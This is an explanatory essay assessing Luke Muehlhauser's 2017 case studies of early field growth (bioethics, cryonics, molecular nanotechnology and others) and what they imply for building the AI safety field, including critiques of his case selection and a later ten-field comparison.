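# Luke Muehlhauser's case studies of early field growth and their use as analogues for AI safety

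## What the 2017 report asked, how it was made and what it found

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines past efforts at field-building, which is deliberate work to enlarge a field of research or advocacy, for example by paying for fellowships, conferences, courses or research centres. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the American grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, traced the early years of eight fields and movements: bioethics, cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them), molecular nanotechnology (Eric Drexler's proposed tiny machines that build objects atom by atom), neoliberalism, the American conservative legal movement, geriatric medicine in the United States, American environmentalism and animal advocacy. Several of these changed law or professional practice within a generation, but cryonics and molecular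 nanotechnology hardly grew. Muehlhauser chose the cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI, which connects them to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, two months after the study came out (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Muehlhauser joined in 2015 after serving as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy says he later led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme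 Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, count the institute among the first organisations to work on the danger that AI could drive humanity extinct. Because Muehlhauser had helped to run some of the research on AI risk, he knew it better than most historians could, but he also had a stake in it when he judged which histories resembled it.

### AI risk research in mid-2016

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organisation would make these risks a major priority for the year. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. Only a few organisations worked on the dangers. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how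 to do the most good with limited resources, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to work on these dangers.

Funding was also scarce. Elon Musk had provided most of the money for a three-year grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, but he had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

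He also worried about making enemies. He thought that publicity about the risks had already led to exaggerated press coverage, and that this could bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. His staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, making a point of including sceptics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptics declined to talk. Most of those they spoke with had not thought much about the subject. The young field therefore had a question that AI researchers were neglecting, some risk of a quarrel with them, and very few patrons. Muehlhauser's histories focus on the same three circumstances.

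Karnofsky's list of work in progress included a search for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow. Muehlhauser's study appeared eleven months later.

### How Muehlhauser chose and read the cases

Muehlhauser began with Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, which included a spreadsheet of cases from the book *The Foundation: A Great American Secret* and a long bibliography by the historian Ben Soskis. He then skimmed the many other cases in *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, asked colleagues for suggestions and added fields whose history he already knew.

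Muehlhauser narrowed the list by how similar each case appeared to AI risk research, as Open Philanthropy perceived it in mid-2016, and by whether good sources on the case seemed to be available. He applied "some combination" of these two criteria, without scores or weights. He then read or skimmed the sources, took notes, and wrote up his impressions of how each field had developed and what donors had contributed.

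The project drew on more than 50 book-length histories, spread very unevenly across the cases. Muehlhauser gave bioethics what he calls a fairly thorough look, with footnotes and long extracts. He treated the other cases more quickly and impressionistically, and to save time he mostly gave no specific sources for his claims about them. For the conservative legal movement, he followed one book, Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), and checked it against a few other works, explaining that he wanted to spend under ten hours on the subject. His main source on the funding of geriatrics was a conversation with Norman Volk, and his main source on animal advocacy was, "in some ways", a conversation with a colleague, Lewis Bollard.

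The 2017 report, in which Muehlhauser covered eight fields by himself, is thin compared with Open Philanthropy's other historical work. The organisation's *History of Philanthropy* page lists nine case studies that it commissioned directly from outside writers, most of them on one programme, law or organisation.

| Case | Outcome | Main funders | Depth of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Displaced doctors as the authority on medical ethics in the US | Foundations; a federal humanities agency | Fairly thorough |
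| Cryonics | Stalled | Largely philanthropists, on a small scale | Quick |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Stalled | Largely philanthropists, on a small scale | Quick, plus talks with early advocates |
| Neoliberalism | Dominant economic outlook in the US and UK by 1980 | A small circle of foundations, businesses and rich individuals | Quick, from friendly and hostile histories |
| Conservative legal movement | Succeeded after a change of strategy | Conservative foundations; corporations | Quick, chiefly one book |
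| American geriatrics | Grew much faster than it otherwise would have | John A. Hartford Foundation | Quick |
| American environmentalism | Very rapid growth in the 1960s and 1970s | Members and small donors; seed money from foundations | Quick |
| Animal advocacy | Gradual growth, with legal and corporate reforms | Members and small donors; large donors only recently | Quick |

The first of Muehlhauser's two general takeaways is that people have already tried most of the "obvious" ways to build up a young field, and that these often work. He means workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and requests for proposals for an academic field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for an advocacy movement. His model case is geriatrics, where the Hartford Foundation paid for most of the obvious things. Many did quite well, some disappointed, and the strategy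 as a whole "worked", though he found it hard to say how efficiently.

The other takeaway is that fields differ enormously, and he names three ways. Their money may come from a few large philanthropists, many small donors, governments or companies. Their donors may be active or passive. As Open Philanthropy defines the terms, a passive funder chooses among proposals that others bring, while an active one helps to set a strategy and looks for partners to carry it out. Their growth may be endogenous, the result of the field's own efforts, or exogenous, the result of outside events such as a change in world politics. This last difference limits the first takeaway, because if outside events caused most of a movement's growth, that growth is weak evidence that efforts such as workshops help a field grow.

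Both takeaways also rest on cases that Muehlhauser studied briefly and did not write up, so readers cannot see part of the evidence. He names AI as the area where Open Philanthropy was most likely to apply the lessons in the short term, but does not return to it in the case histories. Readers have to work out for themselves what the fate of cryonics, for example, implies for AI safety.

### How far a hand-picked set of cases can guide

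A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to guide expectations about it. If earlier projects like yours took three months, yours probably will too, even if your detailed plan has a different timeline. Forecasters call this taking an "outside view". An "inside view" starts from a detailed picture of how the new case works. Muehlhauser (2013) wrote about outside views in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, four years before the case studies. *Model Combination and Adjustment* states that an outside view works best when the past cases share a causal structure with the new one.

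By that test, the growth of AI safety is a more promising subject than the future of AI. However strange the technology turns out to be, the people who study its risks need salaries, students and places to publish, much as bioethicists did. But there is a problem with how Muehlhauser assembled the class of cases.

Muehlhauser looked for cases that resembled AI risk research, a small field with few funders and an uneasy relationship with neighbouring fields. Because he chose the cases for such traits, he could not use them to learn how common those traits are among young fields, or how much they matter compared with traits he did not look for.

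Choosing cases for their good documentation is a more serious problem, because failed fields leave few histories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donors back 100 young fields with the usual workshops and fellowships, and that 20 succeed and 80 fail. If historians write books on 18 of the successes and 4 of the failures, someone relying on those books would conclude that fields with this kind of backing succeed about four times in five, when the true rate is one in five. The claim "often works" has the same weakness, because Muehlhauser gives no count of attempts, no failure rate, and no comparison group of fields that grew without such help. At least one case, neoliberalism, was already labelled a success when it came to his attention through early discussions of a 2016 article on what effective altruists could learn from the neoliberals' rise.

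To his credit, Muehlhauser included two failures, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but both were well publicized. He suggests that they may have suffered because their advocates sought public attention before doing much technical work. But publicity also makes a failed field more likely to be written about, and the popular-science writer Ed Regis covered both. A field that stalled without publicity would have left Muehlhauser little to read. Early popular outreach would therefore show up among well-documented failures even if it did no harm.

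Muehlhauser's sources are nearly all secondary, and several come from participants. The first president of the Hastings Center, an early bioethics institute, wrote one of the histories of bioethics. Drexler wrote one of the histories of molecular nanotechnology, and the account of how scientists treated cryonicists comes from a cryonicist. Founders know things that nobody else does, but they also tend to give founders the credit. Only one person weighed these sources, so readers can't see where someone else would have judged them differently.

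Muehlhauser concedes much of this himself. He writes that his summary of bioethics "might be substantially wrong" and that his impressions of the other cases are "even more likely to be mistaken". He allows that doubtful science may fully explain why the two fields stalled, and says he is very uncertain whether the behaviour he describes made much difference. His main conclusion, that fellowships and conferences often help a young field, is also modest. It is close to what most people would have guessed, and it needs less evidence than a claim about which method works best.

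His 2013 post contains a partial remedy. It responds to a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that everyone who uses the outside view picks a different reference class and gets a different answer. People call the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis". Muehlhauser advised using several classes, weighting each by its relevance, combining them, and then adjusting the result for what one knows about the case at hand. The eight cases provide several classes, so readers need not generalize from one. A reader who knew only neoliberalism might expect decades of patient investment in ideas to win, while one who knew only cryonics might expect lasting exclusion. But Muehlhauser did not weight the cases or make a forecast for AI safety, and those steps are needed to turn the histories into guidance. A later post on the same forum, *Multitudinous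 outside views*, says people rely on reference classes that work badly because they cannot find better ones.

### Influence and later studies

Public signs of influence are few. Muehlhauser (2017) announced the study in *New Report on Early Field Growth* on 26 April 2017. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an index page called *History of philanthropy* that shows 7 points and one comment for the announcement, compared with 34 points for a literature review from the same programme on the Pugwash conferences of scientists. The commenter was enthusiastic and regularly went back to the study when thinking about movement-building or grants. Open Philanthropy includes the study in a reading list on its approach to giving, with a short description that mentions no effect on grants. It does not appear to have said publicly that the study changed a grant.

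The dates suggest that the report mostly confirmed an existing plan. In May 2016 Karnofsky already expected to fund academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops and fellowships, which is close to the list of "obvious" methods that Muehlhauser endorsed the next year. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme, described field-building as the strategy in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He reasoned that nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term course of civilisation, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing. On the technical side he knew what to pay for, namely professors, their doctoral students and workshops. On AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do as AI advances, he admitted that the organisation was "not really sure how to build this field". The history of other fields might have helped most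 there, because the organisation lacked a method.

More recently, *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argued for such spending from first principles, the team's survey work and conversations with people in the field, rather than from historical cases.

Other groups have since tried the same kind of study with more explicit methods. For *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020), a team at the charity Animal Ethics started with ten recently founded academic fields and looked for ones that belonged to the life sciences and combined factual with ethical questions. Animal welfare science and conservation biology clearly met the criteria. The team added cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, mainly because it focuses on animals. It approached sixteen experts, eight of whom agreed to take part, and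 held seven interviews of about 45 minutes. This method improves on one person's reading, though a list of founded fields still leaves out fields that were never founded. The result was close to Muehlhauser's. Animal Ethics found it hard to draw clear generalisations, and thought that many of the actions that had mattered were common-sense ones it would have recommended before the study.

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how moral concern extends to new kinds of beings, traced citations through the literature on rights for AI systems. It found that scholars had often written without knowing of others who shared their interest, and it cited both Muehlhauser and Animal Ethics when it argued that the subject needed its own journals, conferences and institutions. Unlike Muehlhauser, it also compared the growth in publications on its subject with the growth of academic publishing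 as a whole. Both had been exponential since roughly the turn of the century, so some of the subject's growth may reflect the general trend.

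## How bioethics took over a question that doctors had neglected

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, which they mostly took to mean competent, professional care for the patient. Twenty years later, judges, officials and medical schools looked to "bioethicists", many of whom had trained in philosophy or theology. Muehlhauser thinks bioethicists replaced doctors as the authorities largely because doctors had neglected the subject. He relies heavily on *Before Bioethics* (2013) by the philosopher Robert Baker.

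### From dialysis machines to a textbook

New machines raised questions that medical training did not cover. Hospitals had too few dialysis machines, so someone had to choose which patients would get them. Ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, which made it unclear when a patient had died. Scandals added to the pressure. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described 22 unethical experiments on people. Muehlhauser also lists the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left about 400 Black men with syphilis untreated. But the public did not hear of Tuskegee until 1972, as Stevens (2014) points out in *The History of Bioethics*. The first bioethics institutes were already open by then, so Tuskegee can't have started the field.

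Some doctors asked outsiders for help. In 1957 an international congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII when they should stop trying to resuscitate a patient. But the American Medical Association gave little guidance, and most doctors seem to have regarded such questions as a distraction from practising medicine.

A few people then made the questions their full-time work. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969, on the second floor of Callahan's house. Callahan recalled in an essay for The Hastings Center that neither of them had run an organisation or raised money before. They started with a loan from Callahan's mother. Within a year they had grants from the Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities (a federal agency) and two individual donors. The money paid for researchers, workshops, visiting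 scholars and a journal that soon led the field. Their first major project was the definition of brain death. By 1971 the centre was receiving about ten inquiries a day, and by 1977 it had a budget of $1 million.

The Kennedy Institute opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with a $1.35 million grant, and the Kennedy Foundation (1972) reported that the institute was fully operating within six months. Callahan and Gaylin had avoided universities for fear of losing their mix of disciplines, but *Bioethics Centers* reports that the Kennedy Institute set up professorships and a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophy department. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built a research library and edited an encyclopedia of bioethics. The Kennedy Foundation also sponsored an eleven-day course in medical ethics that was equivalent to a full college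 course.

A 1968 proposal in Congress would have created a commission on health, science and society, but surgeons, geneticists and psychiatrists testified against it. In 1974 Congress settled for a temporary commission that could examine only research on human subjects and could not enforce its recommendations. But Congress also told the commissioners to identify the ethical principles behind such research, and they asked philosophers and theologians for papers. Among those they asked was LeRoy Walters, who had written his dissertation on just war. He told an interviewer for HHS, the US health department, that there were no courses in medical ethics when he was a student.

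Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, was the main author of the commission's Belmont Report (1978). It names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. To follow them, researchers must obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits and select subjects fairly. At the same time, Beauchamp was writing a textbook with James Childress, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, as the two recall in a Bioethics Today anniversary essay of the same name. The textbook came out in 1979 with four principles: autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice. According to Baker, it had no competition from medicine, because medical schools had not required ethics, so nobody had published ethics textbooks for them. It had reached eight editions by 2019, and ten translations, according to Bioethics Today's *In Memoriam A Tribute to Tom L Beauchamp* (2025).

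The courts turned to ethicists partly because of a mistake. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court let the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was on a ventilator, consent to its withdrawal. The judges wanted guardians to consult a hospital "ethics committee" before such decisions. Heitman (1995) recounts in *Institutional Ethics Committees* that the judges had taken the idea from an article by a physician, Karen Teel, and wrongly assumed that such committees were common.

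### How fast the change was

Muehlhauser quotes Baker's figures on how many medical schools required a course in medical ethics. None of the 94 schools that replied to a 1972 survey did. By 1984, Baker writes, 84 percent did.

The later figure is probably wrong. *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, gives what appears to be the same 84 percent as the share of schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years, which is a much looser standard than a required ethics course. Coutts (1991), in *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I*, reports a 1982 AMA survey in which only 38 of 127 schools required an ethics course.

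| Year | What schools reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A required course in medical ethics | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | Some required teaching of medical ethics | 6 of 107 |
| 1982 | A required course in medical ethics | 38 of 127 |
| 1985 | Some "human values" teaching in the first two years | 84% |
| 1989 | A separate required course in medical ethics | 43 of 127 |
| 1989 | Medical ethics covered within required courses | 100 of 127 |

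The change was still large. But it took longer than Baker's pair of numbers implies, and most schools fitted ethics into other courses.

Baker's figures for hospital ethics committees have a similar problem. He compares a 1983 survey, in which 4.3 percent of hospitals had a committee, with a 1985 figure of 60 percent. That implies a fourteenfold rise, but the two surveys are not comparable. Heitman traces the 60 percent to a series from the American Hospital Association's society for patient representatives, which had already recorded 26 percent in 1983. In that series, the share a little more than doubled in two years.

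Doctors drove some of that growth. In 1983 the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination. Medical bodies sued, and the paediatricians and hospitals argued that local ethics review would work better than federal oversight. In 1984 the AMA, which had opposed ethics committees, called on hospitals to form them voluntarily. By then doctors had a reason to support the bioethicists' idea, because it could help keep the government out of treatment decisions.

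### Baker's vacuum of moral authority

Historians usually attribute the rise of bioethics to new technology, scandals and the protest movements of the 1960s. Baker objects that none of this was unique to the United States. Europe had the same machines, but its medical societies behaved differently.

From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA made no authoritative rulings on its ethical principles and left each physician to interpret them for himself. Baker compares this to Prohibition, when cola makers filled the gap in the market left by the ban on alcohol. Officials needed someone to negotiate with over dying patients and scarce machines, and they went to outsiders because organised medicine had no position to offer.

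In the Netherlands, by contrast, the Royal Dutch Medical Association agreed rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service limited dialysis to younger patients without any public debate, which shows that a profession can keep control and use it badly. European bioethicists became what Baker calls "second-tier authorities".

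The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a few countries, which differed in many other ways, including how they paid for health care. American doctors also resisted the change. The historian David Rothman describes medical leaders who "fought doggedly" against the national commission. This is consistent with Baker's account if the doctors wanted to keep their authority but had no answers to give. *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, a largely favourable review by Mohr, makes a more serious objection, that Baker says almost nothing about how far formal codes affected what ordinary doctors did. If most of them had always ignored the AMA's code, the AMA's retreat in 1903 left a smaller gap for bioethics to fill than Baker supposes.

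Baker's 2024 book gives more credit than his earlier work did to whistleblowers and outsiders, such as Peter Buxtun, who helped expose the Tuskegee study. Maehle (2025), in *Robert Baker, Making Modern Medical Ethics*, suggests that some readers will give more weight to changes in American health care and to the new institutes and committees. He agrees, however, that organised medicine did not plan the rise of bioethics.

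In Mohr's summary, Baker says the bioethicists stayed because their ideas "worked". Agreed standards for brain death and informed consent let hospitals operate without constant disputes and gave them some legal protection. So the bioethicists needed answers that doctors could accept, as well as a question that doctors had neglected.

### How much the money did

Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much followed. He guesses that the field would have grown much more slowly without the early donors, though he adds that "it's hard to know for sure". He quotes the social scientists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who think it "highly likely" that bioethics "would have been stillborn" without foundation and federal money.

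The institutes plausibly depended on grants, but it is harder to show that they caused the transfer of authority. Congress and the courts would have faced the same questions anyway, and would presumably have asked some theologians, lawyers and philosophers for help. The grants probably made the institutes better prepared to provide it. When the commission began work in 1974, the Hastings Center had been studying such questions for five years, and the Kennedy Institute could supply the commission's main author.

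Much of the rest of the field's success was due to luck. No donor in 1969 could have counted on Congress asking for a list of principles, or on a court mistaking one doctor's proposal for normal practice. The return on this $10–20 million is therefore a poor guide to what a similar sum would achieve in another field.

The historical record is also thin. Stevens wrote in 2014 that professional historians had not yet worked systematically through the archives, and that most accounts came from bioethicists or from social scientists, some of whom had worked alongside them. Muehlhauser could not tell whether the early funders were active or passive, but he noted that many were still alive and could be asked.

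### Whether bioethics did good

People still disagree about whether the growth of bioethics did harm. Its defenders can point to medical practice before the field grew. In 1969 the parents of a baby with Down's syndrome at Johns Hopkins Hospital refused surgery for the baby's blocked intestine, and the baby starved to death over 15 days. Several doctors there did not think the case especially unusual. Rothman concludes that the changes of the 1970s ended the era in which doctors decided such cases alone. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist who helped write the Belmont Report, credits the national commissions with radically changing how American scientists do research.

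Some scientists thought bioethicists were obstructive. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a Hastings Center grant for work on genetic technologies, partly because reviewers saw an "antitechnological" bias and too much weight on individual rights. If such caution delayed useful treatments, it harmed patients, but none of these histories includes an estimate of that harm.

Stevens makes nearly the opposite complaint, that bioethics was too accommodating. In this account, bioethics turned political arguments about the control of science into guidelines for managing science, which helped disputed technologies come into use. The Hastings Center published guidelines for mass genetic screening, but would not join a lawsuit by Black groups against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. The lawyer George Annas thought the national commission had assumed that research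 is good and almost never harmful.

Callahan came to share some of these worries. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz, 2023) describes his growing regret that practical clinical questions had crowded out larger ones about what the new biology would do to society. Callahan said the larger questions had been harder to fund. He also thought that relying on a short list of principles had a "blocking function". He had contributed to the narrowing himself by calling in 1973 for methods that could settle specific cases quickly.

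Counts of courses and committees can't settle this dispute, because they don't show what happened to patients. Dewey relies on the field's growth to measure progress in AI safety, which likewise doesn't show whether AI has become safer.

### Whether AI developers left a similar vacuum

In 2016 AI researchers looked much like the American doctors. They had mostly left the risks of advanced AI to outsiders, who did not have to displace an established authority on the subject.

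The leading developers have since written their own rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, about a document it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's revised rules, which tell models to serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Both companies are taking the kind of positions that the AMA avoided.

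The companies do resemble the AMA's members in that each writes rules for its own models, much as each physician once judged his own conduct, and no professional body sets rules for all of them.

Outside experts have had more influence on official rules. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. One was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including developers. This drafting process is the closest parallel to the American commission of 1974. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter leaves each company to write its own framework for managing serious risks.

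The European medical case therefore seems closer to AI today than the American one. Developers have positions to defend and can negotiate with governments directly, as the Dutch doctors did. They also control access to their most capable models, whereas a philosopher in 1970 could study brain death without a hospital's permission. This comparison is inferred from a handful of documents, and it could change if governments took over more of the rule-making. If it holds, safety researchers outside the companies will have most influence where officials must make a decision but have no settled view. Inside the companies, they will depend more on being useful to developers, which Callahan's experience suggests could narrow the questions they ask.

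## How cryonics and molecular nanotechnology fell out with neighbouring scientists

Bioethicists took over a subject that doctors had mostly left alone, but advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology made claims about subjects on which cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living tissue) and chemists already had strong views. Muehlhauser thinks the quarrels that followed may have stunted both fields.

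Cryonics companies cool their customers to −196°C after legal death and store them in liquid nitrogen. To revive them, future medicine would have to repair the damage from freezing as well as the cause of death. Companies had stored only about 250 people this way when Muehlhauser wrote, half a century after the practice began. Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, does not yet exist. In a 1986 book for general readers, Drexler described tiny machines called "assemblers" that he said could build almost any stable structure.

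### Muehlhauser's three steps

Muehlhauser describes the same sequence in both fields. Advocates went to the general public before they had done much technical work. The press coverage annoyed scientists, who thought an idea with no compelling evidence was getting more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the coverage was bringing in a lot of money.

Advocates then made things worse by speaking dismissively of the established science, whose researchers they most needed to recruit. The scientists responded with "boundary work", the sociologists' term for scientists' efforts to mark some people or claims as outside legitimate science. Boundary work can be as mild as a sceptical remark to a journalist, but it went much further in cryonics.

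### What the cryobiologists did

Most of Muehlhauser's account of this comes from *Cold War* (1991), by Mike Darwin, a leading cryonicist who calls himself one of the "generals" on his side. Darwin quotes letters and minutes that insiders at the Society for Cryobiology, the profession's main body, had passed to cryonicists. He relies on private conversations for other claims.

By early 1970, Darwin writes, members of the Society for Cryobiology had pressed all the cryobiologists on a cryonics advisory board to resign. One of them, Armand Karow, had accepted research money from the Cryonics Society of New York, and believed he later lost a place on the editorial board of the field's journal because of his links with cryonics. In the late 1970s the Society for Cryobiology's president, Harold Meryman, reportedly threatened to organise a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for cryonics.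 The company gave in, and cryonicists had no reliable commercial supplier for nearly a decade. Darwin's source for this was a manager there who wished to remain anonymous.

In 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics organisations and halt their activities. Two years later the Society for Cryobiology changed its bylaws so that its governors could refuse or expel anyone who practised or promoted freezing the dead to revive them. The rule appears in the Society's *Bylaws* (1995), so this evidence comes from the cryobiologists themselves. The cryonicists acknowledged in their own newsletter, *Cryonics* (1983), that the members' vote "went heavily against us". According to a note added to Darwin's article, the Society kept the rule until December 2017.

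In 1985 the Society's board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists on research into cooling dogs to very low temperatures. The board's stated reason was that publication would harm the Society. Cryonicists threatened legal action over accusations of fraud, and Darwin says the accusations then mostly stopped.

### Whether outreach and rudeness caused it

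Darwin's chronology only partly fits Muehlhauser's sequence. Popular outreach did come first. Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964 and expected it to start a mass movement, according to *The growth and decline of cryonics* (2016). But cryobiologists were divided about the book at first. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, who later became one of the harshest critics of cryonics, advised the New York society on how to freeze its first patient.

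The disparagement seems to have come last. Darwin says that cryonicists responded mildly to criticism until the mid-1970s, then tried to reopen discussions, and became aggressive only by the mid-1980s, after the Society had changed its bylaws. He is not a neutral judge of how his own side behaved, but he is also the main source for the boundary work, and it is awkward to rely on him for that while ignoring his account of what came before it.

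According to his history, cryonicists also provoked cryobiologists by already freezing people and charging for it. Several cryobiologists said they would have no objection if cryonicists stopped doing this and paid for basic research instead. Peter Mazur, a director of the Society, gave its lawyer three reasons for keeping "body-freezers" out: their approach had no scientific validity, the press attention was damaging, and "they charge their clients money".

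Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, describes how the New York society folded in 1974. In 1979 nine abandoned bodies, thawed and badly decayed, were found in a Californian society's vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth. Persidsky's letter and the new bylaw followed within three years. The scandal was reason enough for cryobiologists to want some distance from cryonics, even if they weren't jealous of its press coverage.

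Even so, publicity probably did some harm. People who wanted to know about cryonics often contacted the Society by mistake, and David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs, complained that the press ignored his research in favour of "cadaver freezers".

Darwin also suggests that research funding might have helped the two sides get on. In the early 1970s, people with spinal injuries set up groups to fund research on regrowing nerves, which most doctors thought impossible. The few researchers in the area were glad to have the money. Cryonicists had little money to offer, and when the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman proposed in 1974 to test how well their freezing methods worked, they turned him down because they couldn't afford it. Ettinger and another early leader, Saul Kent, thought that enough research funding would have bought the cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence.

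### How Drexler lost his place in nanotechnology

Muehlhauser says much less about the chemists and lists no boycotts or bans. His main evidence is that Drexler was largely left out when, by Muehlhauser's account, President George W. Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003. This research programme favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology.

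The date is wrong, because the initiative began under Bill Clinton in 2000 and Bush signed a related act in 2003. The error matters because Muehlhauser supports his account with a passage by Ed Regis about a clash in December 2003, when *Chemical and Engineering News* published an exchange in which the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work. By then the programme was about three years old, so the exchange can't explain why the programme started with other kinds of research. Regis also writes that some scientists had always seen Drexler as "part of the lunatic fringe", which suggests a longer history of disbelief.

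A neighbouring field, DNA nanotechnology, did better. In 1982 Ned Seeman published a paper on building lattices out of DNA, and he spent about twenty years working out how to do it. By the early 2000s researchers could fold DNA into chosen shapes and make molecules that "walked", and many new groups joined in. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, date the field's establishment to 2001, partly because of the new federal initiative. Seeman had a more modest goal than Drexler, and his experiments worked, so we can't use the comparison to judge how much Drexler's publicity hurt him. But there was clearly support for building things at the molecular scale once someone had results.

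### Whether the ideas failed on their merits

Muehlhauser grants that doubtful feasibility may fully explain both failures. This explanation is hard to separate from the quarrels, because scientists are most likely to shut out people whose claims they think are impossible.

A field can keep going even when its goal is distant. As Darwin points out, governments had spent $20 billion on fusion power over forty years without finding out whether it would ever be practical. But fusion researchers worked from accepted physics and had machines that produced some fusion, whereas nobody had revived a frozen person or built an assembler.

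Persidsky, a critic of cryonics, told the funeral regulator that enzymes released soon after death would digest the body's cells. Darwin cites an experiment on poisoned liver cells in which most of the structures holding those enzymes were still intact after four hours. If Darwin is right, Persidsky's argument was bad, but this does little to show that anyone could repair a frozen brain.

*The growth and decline of cryonics* puts more of the blame on the sellers. In one German survey, 22 percent of respondents could imagine having their bodies stored this way, yet American cryonics organisations had only a couple of thousand members. The article attributes the low membership to high cost, amateurish marketing and a cult image. It also holds the scientists partly responsible, because the Society's opposition reinforced the cult image, which put mainstream research funding out of reach.

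### A comparison of ten technology fields

Two case histories are too few to show which explanation is right. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who worked on a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried a more systematic comparison. They asked how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, meaning they can attract the money and expertise they need without relying on one small group of people or funders.

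They chose ten fields and recorded, for each year of a field's history, whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a prestigious advocate, an early prototype or funding that tolerated failure. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches, and judged for themselves when the field had become self-sustaining.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | What seems to have tipped it |
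|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Governments admitted to rival programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop united its researchers |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | First fully solid lithium battery |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | An algorithm with implications for security, then public funding |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Better tools and the federal initiative |
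| RNA vaccines | 2005 | A way to avoid dangerous inflammation |
| Cultured meat | 2013 | A public tasting of a prototype burger |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Never | |
| Engineered negligible senescence (repairing the damage of ageing) | Never | |

The eight successful fields took between 5 and 63 years from the first deliberate work to become self-sustaining, with a median of 18. The two failed fields had already been going for 31 and 40 years. Both had received more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, for at least a decade from funders who accepted a risk of failure, so a complete lack of money did not hold them back.

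Two factors separated the eight successful fields from the two failures. All eight had early prototypes and no notable pushback from mainstream science in the year they became self-sustaining. In 2020 the two failures had no prototypes and faced pushback.

With only ten fields, a clean split like this can happen by luck. There are 45 ways to choose two fields out of ten, so a factor present in exactly eight fields has a one in 45 chance of being missing from these two. A factor present in more or fewer than eight can't produce the split. If all 29 factors were present in exactly eight fields, the expected number of clean splits by chance would be about 0.64. If the factors were also independent of one another, two or more splits would occur about one time in seven. Both figures are probably too high, because several factors were missing from most of the successes.

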